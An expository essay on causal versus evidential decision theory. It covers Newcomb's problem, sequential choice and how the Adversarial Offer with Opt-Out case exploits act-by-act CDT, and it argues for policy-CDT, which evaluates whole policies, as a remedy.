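# Choosing whole policies in causal decision theory as an answer to dynamic inconsistency

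## Causal decision theory and sequences of choices

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a rational agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, counting only what the option would cause. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis worked out the early versions of CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. The main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), holds that an agent should choose the option that would lead her to expect the best outcome if she chose it, whether or not it causes that outcome.

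Philosophers have mostly compared the two theories on single choices, but sequences of choices raise a further difficulty for CDT. An agent follows act-by-act CDT if she applies CDT to each choice when it arises and treats her own later choices as events to predict, like the weather. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a sale of two boxes in which a buyer who reasons this way, facing a seller who can predict him, pays a fee he could have refused. The paper also discusses a repair, policy-CDT, under which the agent finds the policy with the highest causal expected utility and then follows it. A policy specifies what the agent does at every choice she may face in the sequence.

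### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem was the first case to divide causal from evidential decision theorists. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that she would take only that box. She knows all of this except what the forecast was.

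| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking one. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Causal decision theorists therefore argue for taking both boxes on grounds of dominance. One option dominates another if it yields more under every dependency hypothesis, Lewis's term for a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Only two dependency hypotheses matter here, one for each column, and each determines what both options would pay.

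The argument works only if the columns are dependency hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redraws the table with the columns "the prediction was right" and "the prediction was wrong". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither choice is better in both columns. But whether the prediction was right depends partly on what the agent chooses. A causal decision theorist instead sorts the possibilities by what is in the opaque box, because the agent's choice has no effect on that.

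An evidential decision theorist compares how much the agent should expect to get, given each choice. If she takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it and the million is there. If she takes both, the predictor very probably foresaw that too and she gets $1,000, so the evidential decision theorist recommends taking one.

### The two formulas

In the notation of Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, C gives the agent's credences (her degrees of belief), u gives her utilities, and w ranges over possible worlds, complete ways things could be. C(w|a) is her credence in w on the supposition that she chooses a. EDT ranks options by

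V(a) = Σ C(w|a) · u(w), summing over worlds w,

and CDT ranks them by

U(a) = Σ C(k) · V(a and k), summing over dependency hypotheses k.

In the formula for U, V(a and k) is the value of choosing a when k holds, which in Newcomb's problem is one cell of the table, so CDT can use it without conceding anything to EDT. V(a) can be expanded in the same way, into Σ C(k|a) · V(a and k), and the two sums differ only in their weights. EDT weights each dependency hypothesis by its probability given the choice of a, whereas CDT uses its unconditional probability, which is the same for every option because choosing a does nothing to bring k about.

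Now let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. For EDT:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

One box wins by a wide margin. For CDT, write p for the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

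Taking both boxes scores $1,000 higher for every value of p. The predictor's 99% accuracy affects the calculation only through p. If an agent is certain that she will take both boxes, p is 0.01, and U is 10,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. If she is certain that she will take one, p is 0.99, and the figures are 990,000 and 991,000. Whenever one option dominates another, U ranks the dominant option higher because it applies the same weights to both rows. V can weight the rows differently, which can reverse the order.

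The figure is 11,000 under both theories because a causal decision theorist who is sure that she will take both boxes expects exactly what an evidential decision theorist would forecast for her. CDT therefore does not make her overly optimistic about her prospects. This matters in a sequence of choices, where she has to value situations in which she will be the one choosing.

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, and people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that both sides accept this. The standard causalist reply, from Gibbard and Harper, is that a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that this has no bearing on who chose well. Meacham finds the reply unsatisfying. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe only that the argument from riches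 has not settled the debate, and they suggest that a stronger argument would need a case in which the causal decision theorist pays to end up worse off. He never does so in Newcomb's problem, because he can work out that the opaque box will be empty and so wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. To make such a loss certain with a fallible predictor, Oesterheld and Conitzer turned to a sequence of choices.

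### Decision trees and policies

A decision tree represents a sequence of choices as branching paths that end in outcomes. The agent chooses which branch to take at some nodes. The state of the world determines the branch at the other nodes, and the agent may learn something from which branch occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* works through the standard small example, which has two choice points and no predictor.

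Ulysses has to sail past the island of the sirens. He must first choose whether to have his crew tie him to the mast or to sail untied. If he is tied, he makes no further choices and reaches home with some humiliation. If he is untied, he will hear the sirens sing and then choose whether to stay on the island for good or sail on home. Before setting out, he would most like to sail untied and get home. Being tied is his second choice, and staying on the island is far worse than either. Any utilities in that order will do, say 10, 8 and 0. But hearing the song will change his preferences, and he will then prefer to stay.

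This tree has three policies: be tied; sail untied and stay; sail untied and go home. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, call policies "plans" and require each one to name one move for every choice point the agent could reach by following it. If the agent will learn something along the way, the policy has to cover each thing she might learn. In one of their trees, she can stop at once, or she can wait to find out whether some event has happened and then pick between two options. That makes five policies, one for stopping and four for the ways of combining a choice if the event has happened with a choice if it hasn't.

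A myopic chooser ignores what he will want later. He treats all three of Ulysses' policies as open to him, likes "sail untied and go home" best, and sets off without the ropes. Then he hears the song and stays, which gets him 0, the worst result by his original ranking.

A sophisticated chooser starts at the end of the decision tree and works backward. He would stay at the second choice, so sailing untied is worth 0 to him now, and he prefers the ropes, which are worth 8. In this calculation, he treats his later choice as a fact about the world, with probability 1 that he stays and 0 that he sails on. Act-by-act CDT is sophisticated choice that uses causal expected utilities at every step.

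A resolute chooser adopts the best policy at the outset and keeps to it. A resolute Ulysses sails untied, hears the song, wants to stay, and goes home anyway, for a payoff of 10. This would undoubtedly be the best result, but there is doubt about whether it makes sense to tell someone to choose against the preferences he has when he chooses. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended doing so in a 1990 book. Ulysses is an awkward example, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute choice departs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that he doesn't meet, because the song changes his attitudes; defenders of resolute choice have typically had in mind agents with unusual preferences about risk.

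Resolving to follow a plan is also different from binding oneself to it. An agent who binds herself fixes her later choices irrevocably in advance, so she never faces the second choice. Meacham distinguishes between two senses of "binding", having extra options that lead straight to the end of the decision tree and having the willpower to do as one planned. Being tied to the mast is an option of the first kind, but it lowers Ulysses's utility. If he could bind himself to sailing home untied without losing any utility, he would do so, and he would get his 10 without needing any willpower.

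### Dynamic inconsistency and sure losses

Ulysses is dynamically inconsistent because the policy he favours at the start does not match what he would choose later. A decision theory can also be dynamically inconsistent, when the policy it recommends at one time conflicts with the choices it recommends at another. Under Huttegger and Rothfus's exact condition, an agent is consistent only if, for every policy she finds acceptable at one node, the rest of that policy is still acceptable to her at any later node she could reach by following it. A policy she rejected at first may become acceptable later without violating this condition.

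Ulysses is inconsistent over time because the song changes what he wants. A causal decision theorist can be inconsistent even if she wants the same thing, money, throughout. Suppose she hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has studied her. CDT then recommends that she commit to taking one box, and even pay to do so, because committing now would cause the million to be there. After the predictor has done its work, CDT recommends taking both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't count this against the theory, because the agent has lost her causal influence over the box in the meantime. Evidential decision theorists are inconsistent in the same way when both boxes are transparent, since they would pay to commit to taking one box before looking but take both afterward.

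An inconsistent agent can lose money by paying to protect herself from her own inconsistency. Suppose she prefers policy A to policy B but foresees that she will switch to B partway through. She may then pay a fee to lock in A, and she ends up with A minus the fee when she could have had A without paying. Huttegger and Rothfus give this as a reason why inconsistent agents tend to be exploitable. Sophisticated Ulysses similarly uses foresight to avoid the island, but he loses 2 units to humiliation and so misses the full 10 that was available for coming home without it.

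Decision theorists study such losses as Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose the bettor money however things turn out. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 to get $1 back. Those bets can all be placed at once, but in a diachronic Dutch book the offers come at different times, on a scheme the agent knows in advance, and lead her to a sure loss that she could have avoided. Spencer defines an agent as exploited in the corresponding way if she took a sequence of options that she knew would bring her less than the amount she knew another available sequence would bring.

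Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating an expected loss, so a causal decision theorist can always contest the claim that an option loses money on average. A sure loss is better evidence in this dispute because the agent loses money whatever happens, so the choice of probabilities doesn't matter.

Many decision theorists take a sure loss as a sign that the agent's principles are at fault. They object that her choices are self-defeating, because her principles kept her from an available sequence that was better by her own standards. Their objection doesn't depend on her actually going broke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, she may never meet a clever bookmaker, and she can always refuse to bet. Much of the support for expected utility theory comes from arguments of this sort. Gustafsson's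 *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends several of the theory's axioms by constructing money pumps, series of trades that an agent finds attractive one at a time but that leave her with what she started with and less money. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to rely on such arguments for expected utility theory but ignore them when they count against CDT.

Other philosophers deny that exploitability implies irrationality, and they have a good counterexample. According to the Reflection principle, if you suppose that you will later give some claim a probability of 90%, you should on that supposition give it 90% now. Anyone who violates Reflection is open to a diachronic Dutch book. But David Christensen imagines a man who has just swallowed a drug that will convince him, within the hour, that he can fly. Even supposing that he will soon believe he can fly, the man should not think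 it likely, so he is right to violate Reflection although this makes him exploitable. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, also questions whether exploitability must be proof of irrationality, after comparing the Dutch book against violators of Reflection with a money pump that works even on agents who look ahead.

The drug case is an imperfect analogy for CDT, though. The man distrusts his later self because a drug will have impaired it, whereas a causal decision theorist who pays to avoid making her next choice expects to be unimpaired and still following CDT. Her defenders need another argument, and Spencer, who rejects CDT on different grounds, supplies one. He treats the agent at the earlier and later times as two players in a game. In some sequences, this game is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better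 off if both cooperated. Each of her choices can then be rational even though together they are certain to lose her money.

This rests on a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common. On this view, an agent can adopt at will any option now open to her, but not a sequence of choices, because she has to make each choice when its time comes. A sequence is then rational if each choice in it is, and the money lost by the end is not a separate reason to criticize it.

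## How a causal decision theorist comes to accept a sure loss

### Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer start from a single sale, which they call Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about how much money he makes on average, and he has no randomising device whose outcome the seller can't predict.

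The buyer's net gain depends on what he does and on what she predicted:

| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

No row dominates another, so a causal decision theorist can't settle the matter as he settles Newcomb's problem. He needs probabilities. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. They add up to 1, and he uses the same three numbers whichever option he is evaluating, because nothing he does today can change yesterday's prediction. B1 holds money if she predicted B2 or no purchase, and B2 holds money if she predicted B1 or no purchase:

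P(money in B1) = p0 + p2

P(money in B2) = p0 + p1

Together these come to 2p0 + p1 + p2, which equals 1 + p0 and so is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to 1 or more can't both be below one half. At least one box therefore has, in the buyer's eyes, an even chance or better of holding $3, and for that box

U(buy) = P(money in the box) × $3 − $1 ≥ ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, at least one box is worth $0.50 or more to him under CDT, while buying nothing is worth $0. For example, if his probabilities are 50% for B1, 30% for B2 and 20% for no purchase, B1 is worth $0.50 to him and B2 is worth $1.10, so he buys B2.

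The seller, by contrast, expects the buyer to lose an average of $0.25 per sale. Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she predicted this and left that box empty. If she predicted that he would buy the other box or nothing, his box contains $3. It is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and he pays $1 for it. An evidential decision theorist would make the same calculation as the seller and decline to buy.

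As soon as the buyer has paid, he adopts the seller's figure. He can now treat his purchase as evidence of what she predicted, and he concludes that his box is probably empty. He could have foreseen before paying that he would regret the purchase.

Some causal decision theorists deny that their theory tells the buyer to take a box. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the argument relies on the probabilities the buyer has before he deliberates. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT on which an option has to maximise expected utility at the moment of choice, and neither box does. A buyer who becomes sure he will take B1 should think, with probability 0.75, that she predicted B1, which makes B1 worth −$0.25 and B2 at least $1.25. Buying nothing also fails this test, because a buyer who is sure he will walk away should think that both boxes are probably full. Schwarz concludes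 that the buyer should remain undecided.

The inequality above holds for every set of probabilities, including those of a buyer halfway through deliberating, so CDT never ranks walking away first. Schwarz's disagreement is therefore about whether a buyer may act on a ranking that his own act would overturn. His proposal concerns single choices and is related to proposals that the buyer should randomise or choose only ratifiable options (ones that still look best once he is certain of choosing them).

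### From an expected loss to a sure one

The $0.25 is only an expected loss, which a causal decision theorist can dispute. If the seller could predict perfectly, the buyer would lose his dollar every time and could not dispute the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which the buyer is sure to lose even though the seller's predictions are often wrong.

The buyer's regret suggests a way to produce a sure loss. After the sale, the seller could offer to take back the box and refund his dollar for a small fee, say $0.20. The buyer now expects to lose $0.25 on average if he keeps the box, so he would accept. But he knows the rules. If he foresees that he will return whatever he buys, then buying a box just means losing the fee, and he may not buy one.

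Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* gets around this with a different puzzle, Death in Damascus. A man must stay in the city or run, and Death has predicted which he will do and will be waiting for him. In Demski's version, the man takes each course with probability 50% and, reasoning causally, gives himself a 50% chance of escape. When he chooses, he can also make a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. He expects to gain half a unit, so he takes it. Right after he acts, before he learns anything more, a bookmaker offers him half a unit in exchange for 3 units if he survives. He now treats his own act as evidence, sees no hope of surviving, and accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies. Even if he foresees the later deal, the side bet still looks like a gain, because turning it down wouldn't stop the bookmaker from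 making the later offer or him from accepting it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead put the extra choice before the sale. In Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and fills the boxes accordingly. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20.

Paying costs him $0.20 for certain. The value of declining depends on what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he follows CDT and will therefore buy a box, though he may not yet know which one. He also knows that the seller is right three times in four, so the box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding $3. Declining is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to him, so he pays the $0.20, even though he knows that he would keep his money if he turned down both offers.

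The buyer's figure for declining on Monday seems to contradict his figure for buying on Tuesday, but both come out of the same formula. Suppose he is sure that he will buy one of the boxes, thinks each equally likely, and is sure that the seller predicted one or the other. Each prediction then has probability one half. When he considers B1 on Tuesday, he supposes that he takes B1 under either prediction:

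U(buy B1) = ½ × (−$1) + ½ × $2 = $0.50

On Monday the option he evaluates is declining, which leaves Tuesday's purchase open, and he expects his purchase to match her prediction three times in four. If she predicted B1, declining is worth 0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25. If she predicted B2, it is worth the same, so

U(decline) = ½ × (−$0.25) + ½ × (−$0.25) = −$0.25.

The causal decision theorist has the same beliefs about the boxes on both days. On Monday he treats his purchase as varying with the prediction, as an onlooker would, but on Tuesday he holds the prediction fixed when choosing what to buy.

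Suppose he instead values whole courses of action on Monday, using the same probabilities. "Decline, then buy B1" and "decline, then buy B2" are each worth $0.50, and "decline, then buy nothing" is worth $0. Oddly, every course that begins with declining is worth more than paying $0.20, even though declining, valued as a single act, is worth less than paying. Policy-CDT ranks whole courses, so it never recommends paying.

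Spencer describes the same pattern in a case called Two Rooms. An agent who enters Room 1 gets $35. In Room 2 she may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, which hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has put the $100 in whichever box he expected her not to take, or $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. The causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and a causal decision theorist in Room 2 takes a box instead of the envelope. She knows that she would do this and would almost certainly find the box empty, so she chooses Room 1 and gets $35, although she could have had $40 for certain by taking the envelope in Room 2.

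Two Rooms also limits Spencer's prisoner's-dilemma defence of sure losses, which works only if the agent's earlier and later selves disagree about which courses of action are better. If she thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value every course through Room 2 at $40 or $50, so neither has a reason to want $35. The same is true of the opt-out case, where on both days the buyer ranks every course that includes declining above paying.

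### Which choice is at fault

Paying on Monday is sensible given what the buyer will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would pay even if he followed EDT on Monday, as long as he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. If the seller expects him to buy a box, she would rather he turned down her Monday offer, because a sale earns her $0.25 on average and the opt-out only $0.20. The prospect of buying a box exposes him to the sure loss. Spencer likewise thinks the agent's mistake is her disposition to take a box in Room 2, and finds nothing wrong with her avoiding the room while she has that disposition. Even Schwarz thinks it would be fine to pay the $0.20 if you knew that you were stupidly inclined to buy a box.

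The case depends on several assumptions. The seller has to make her prediction before Monday. If she made it on Monday night, what the buyer resolved to do during the day might affect what she put in the boxes, which would give him an ordinary causal reason to make a resolution. The buyer also has to know all the rules in advance, since otherwise he could blame the loss on a rule he hadn't known about. The seller predicts only what he would do at the sale, not whether he will pay to opt out. And he can't bind himself on Monday to a course of action for Tuesday. If he could, binding himself to refuse both boxes would leave him $0.20 better off than paying to opt out, whatever the boxes contained. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this last assumption is realistic because people can't commit themselves at will to arbitrary future acts.

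One can also object to the label "Dutch book", because by convention the bookmaker must not know more than the bettor, and the seller knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this objection by adding a third party who makes the prediction, fills the boxes and gives them to the seller closed. The seller never looks inside, so she knows as much about the contents as the buyer does, and the calculations are unchanged.

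### Why this differs from committing in advance in Newcomb's problem

Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards she takes both. She can explain the change by saying that the examination ended her influence over whether the million is there. If the boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist can explain a similar change by saying that she has now looked inside.

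The opt-out case has no such event between the two choices. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence them on Monday or Tuesday. He learns nothing new about them overnight, and he wants money on both days. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, his valuations differ only because CDT treats his present choice differently from his past and future choices. They add that this kind of dynamic inconsistency leads to a Dutch book, whereas philosophers often defend other kinds by arguing that they don't.

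In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed reaches much the same diagnosis from other sequences in which causal decision theorists are certain to lose, including one that adds a bet to Newcomb's problem. When an agent evaluates an act by CDT, she ignores what the act would indicate about things it doesn't cause. Once she has acted, she uses that evidence in her next decision, and a bookmaker can profit from the difference. Ahmed blames the assumption that people's special perspective on the acts they are contemplating entitles them to disregard correlations that any observer could see.

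A causal decision theorist can reply that something does change on Tuesday, because the buyer can now make a choice that he could only predict on Monday. This is true, and it matters a good deal to anyone who thinks that agents can choose only among the acts now open to them. But it is a weaker excuse than the one available in Newcomb's problem, because it isn't based on anything about the boxes, the buyer's evidence about them or his goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves urge caution about judging decision theories by sequences of choices, and say that the subject needs more research. They also note that a critic who sets all sequences aside still has to explain the expected loss in the single sale.

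### Whether such a seller could exist

The best defence of CDT would be a proof that no causal decision theorist can ever meet this seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree, but they show how little skill she needs. The buyer is going to take one of two boxes, so she would be right half the time if she guessed at random. Suppose she does slightly better and is right with probability ½ + ε. She then adjusts the prize. Call it x dollars instead of 3. The buyer always gives at least one box an even chance of holding the prize, so he is sure to find one worth buying if

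½x − 1 > 0, which means x > 2.

The box he buys actually holds the prize with probability ½ − ε, so the seller makes money on average if

1 − (½ − ε)x > 0, which means x < 2/(1 − 2ε).

The scheme works with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). Such a prize exists whenever ε is above zero, so the buyer is safe from every such seller only if he is completely unpredictable. At 75% accuracy, ε is 0.25 and the upper limit is $4, so the original $3 falls within the range. At 55% accuracy, the limit drops to about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, the seller would make 5.5 cents per sale on average, and on Monday she could charge the buyer any amount below that to call the sale off.

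Most people fall into patterns even when they are trying to be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the sale to rock-paper-scissors, where each player also wants to do what the other doesn't expect. One online program that plays the game by predicting its opponents' moves had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. But the program could use its opponents' earlier moves, and a seller who meets a buyer only once would have no earlier moves to use.

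More recent work on Newcomb's problem partly supports the assumption that the seller could predict well enough. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that present-day technology could build a predictor accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, using ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose. With the usual prizes, the predictor needs an accuracy of only a little over 50%. Neal is a two-boxer, so bias against CDT doesn't explain his conclusion. But he also argues that nobody could build one sequential variant, Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance", without a machine that simulates the agent's thoughts, so a predictor may be feasible in one problem but not in another.

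Adversarial Offer seems harder to stage than Newcomb's problem in one respect. A two-boxer takes both boxes whatever he thinks the predictor foresaw, but the buyer in Adversarial Offer acts only on his guesses about the prediction. If he spotted the pattern that the seller was relying on, he would go against it. The rock-paper-scissors record is therefore better evidence than Neal's predictors, because those players were trying to be unpredictable and lost anyway.

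A defender might say that anyone so predictable isn't following CDT, because following it includes outguessing the seller or choosing too randomly for her to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. A seller who has the source code can run a copy and see which box it picks, however clever the program is. The defender would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. In principle the same goes for any physical agent that chooses deterministically, since someone could copy it atom by atom.

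The seller also has a financial motive that Newcomb's predictor lacks, since anyone who can predict causal decision theorists even slightly better than chance can make money by seeking them out. Someone who thinks that CDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem may keep using it on the grounds that nobody is likely to offer them a million dollars for being predictable, but that reason does not apply to the seller's offer.

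## The case for choosing a whole policy at once

The buyer in the opt-out case can't bind himself on Monday to a course of action for Tuesday, so Oesterheld and Conitzer consider changing his decision theory instead. Under policy-CDT, the buyer works out which policy he would have bound himself to on Monday and then follows it, although nothing forces him to. They mention related ideas, including Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and Gauthier's 1989 argument that agents in Newcomb-like problems should evaluate plans instead of single decisions.

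The formula for causal expected utility stays as it was, except that a policy π takes the place of an act:

U(π) = Σ C(k) · V(π and k), summing over dependency hypotheses k.

C(k) is the agent's credence in k at the evaluation point, the moment whose beliefs and causal facts she uses to compare policies. In the opt-out case, this is Monday, when the buyer makes his first choice.

### The four policies in the opt-out case

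The buyer can pay to opt out, or he can decline and then buy B1, B2 or nothing. The payoff of each policy depends on where the seller put the money.

| | Money in B1 only | Money in B2 only | Money in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Decline, buy B1 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Decline, buy B2 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Decline, buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buying nothing dominates opting out because it pays $0.20 more in every column. Its causal expected utility is therefore $0.20 higher whatever probabilities the buyer gives to the three columns, so policy-CDT never recommends opting out.

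But policy-CDT doesn't recommend buying nothing either. CDT always values buying at least one box at $0.50 or more, so the buyer turns down Monday's offer and buys a box on Tuesday. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, policy-CDT makes no difference to Adversarial Offer itself, which has only one choice, and the buyer still loses money there in expectation. By the seller's figures he loses $0.25 on average, slightly more than the opt-out would have cost him, but the loss is no longer certain, because his box may hold $3 and leave him $2 ahead.

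The two theories' recommendations differ only on Monday. If his probabilities haven't changed by Tuesday, act-by-act CDT recommends buying the same box as his policy does. Using policy-CDT on Tuesday alone therefore wouldn't help, because on Monday he would still value declining at −$0.25 and would still pay. Policy-CDT works only if he also ranks whole policies on Monday, which means turning down an offer that he expects would save him five cents.

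### Why a dominated policy never comes first

The same reasoning works for any number of offers. Suppose that policy π′ yields more than policy π under every dependency hypothesis. Then

U(π′) − U(π) = Σ C(k) · [V(π′ and k) − V(π and k)].

Every bracket is positive, and the weights C(k) are probabilities that add up to 1, so the sum is positive. Policy π therefore scores less than π′ and can't have the highest score. The proof uses the same weights for both policies, which is right only if the choice of policy doesn't affect which dependency hypothesis holds. The opt-out case meets this condition because the seller filled the boxes on Sunday. The condition would fail if the buyer judged his policies from some moment before her prediction.

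Suppose one available policy is to refuse every offer, and refusing pays $0 under every dependency hypothesis. Refusing then dominates any policy that loses money under every hypothesis, so the agent never chooses such a policy.

Choosing a whole policy protects an agent only from losses that would occur whatever the boxes held. If the seller predicted perfectly, the buyer would lose his dollar every time he bought a box, but he would still buy one if he followed policy-CDT. Buying B1 isn't a dominated policy even then, because it would have paid $2 if she had predicted that he would buy B2. He can work out in advance that she won't have predicted B2 if he buys B1, but under CDT he can't use that fact when he compares policies.

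Policy-CDT can still help against a perfect predictor. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives an example in a comment on Schwarz's blog post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle (A for B, B for C or C for A). A predictor she trusts completely has forecast which box she will end up with. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next one in the circle, and put a bill for $100 in the third.

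Suppose she has picked A, and let x be her credence that she will keep it. If she is going to keep it, A is empty and B holds $100. If she is going to swap, B is empty and A holds the bill. So

U(keep A) = x × $0 + (1 − x) × (−$100) = 100x − 100

U(swap for B) = x × $100 + (1 − x) × $0 − $60 = 100x − 60

Swapping is $40 better than keeping for every value of x, and the same calculation applies to the other two boxes. Under act-by-act CDT, she always pays the $60 and ends up with an empty box that she could have picked for free at the start. "Take B and keep it" dominates "take A and swap it for B" by $60, so policy-CDT rules out swapping. Policy-CDT doesn't determine which box she should take, since each box looks worse as soon as she leans toward it, but whichever one she keeps, she breaks even instead of losing $60.

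### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the agent uses a single set of beliefs, knows all the offers in advance and carries out the policy she chooses.

Spencer's variation on one of Ahmed's cases shows why the beliefs must not change partway. The agent faces Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor predicted that she would take it alone, and a $50 debt if he predicted that she would take both. Before she looks inside, she must also bet on whether he was right. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75, and if she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

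| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

If she thinks the two columns equally likely, the policy in the last row scores highest, at $35. Suppose she starts to follow it by taking both boxes, then re-evaluates the two bets with updated beliefs. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she now thinks there is a 10% chance that the opaque box holds $50. Betting that he was wrong is now worth −$45 and betting that he was right is worth −$15, so she switches her bet and loses $15 for certain. She ends up following a dominated policy, which no single set of probabilities would have ranked first, because she chose the boxes using her old beliefs and the bet using her new ones.

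Her beliefs may keep changing even before she acts. Neal points out that in Ahmed's original version, causal expected utility is unstable whether the agent applies CDT to whole strategies or only to the first act. With Spencer's numbers, leaning toward the last row makes her think the debt is more likely. Once her credence in the $50 falls below 45%, the certain $25 in the second row looks better, but leaning toward one box makes the $50 seem likely again. A full statement of policy-CDT would have to specify which of these probabilities to use. The dominance proof holds for all of them, so neither dominated row ranks first at any stage of her deliberation.

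The first row of the table is also dominated, by the last, but some decision theorists would object to ruling it out. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential decision theorist values "one box, bet he was right" at $55, more than any other policy. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, argue that the causal dominance principle is false and defend two-boxing on other grounds. We can reject opting out without the principle, because opting out is certain to cost $0.20 and buying nothing is certain to cost nothing. Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore agree that a buyer who could choose either policy shouldn't opt out.

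The refund offer that Oesterheld and Conitzer considered and dropped shows why the agent has to know the offers in advance. Suppose a buyer following policy-CDT has just bought a box, and the seller surprises him with an offer to take it back for a $0.20 fee. His policy doesn't cover this, and if he falls back on CDT, he returns the box and loses $0.20 whatever the boxes held. If he had known about the refund, "buy a box and return it" would have been one of the policies he could choose, and buying nothing would have dominated it. Following policy-CDT, he would have bought a box and kept it.

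He would then have to stick to the policy he chose. Once he has paid, he would rather have the refund, and if he takes it, he has followed the dominated policy after all. The proof establishes which policies can rank first, but not whether an agent would stick to one she no longer prefers.

### Valuing present and future acts alike

Policy-CDT blocks a Dutch book, but the deeper reason to adopt it is that an agent should value her present and future acts in the same way. Under act-by-act CDT she doesn't, which is why the buyer treats Tuesday's purchase as evidence about the boxes when she considers it on Monday, but not when she decides on Tuesday.

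There are two ways to remove this asymmetry. Ahmed would have the buyer treat all his acts as evidence on both days. Under policy-CDT, the buyer treats none of his acts as evidence, and on Monday he already regards Tuesday's purchase as something he is deciding.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Schwarz sets out an argument for the second approach. In Ahmed's original sequence, the agent chooses boxes and then bets on the predictor. Between the two choices she learns only what she herself did, and what she wants doesn't change. So it shouldn't matter whether she makes the choices one after the other or both at once, and making both at once is a single choice among combinations of acts. A decision theory should therefore give the same advice whether we describe her situation as one combined decision or as two separate ones, but act-by-act CDT doesn't. Schwarz rejects the argument's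 conclusion because he thinks the agent controls only the act in front of her, so the combined decision misdescribes her situation.

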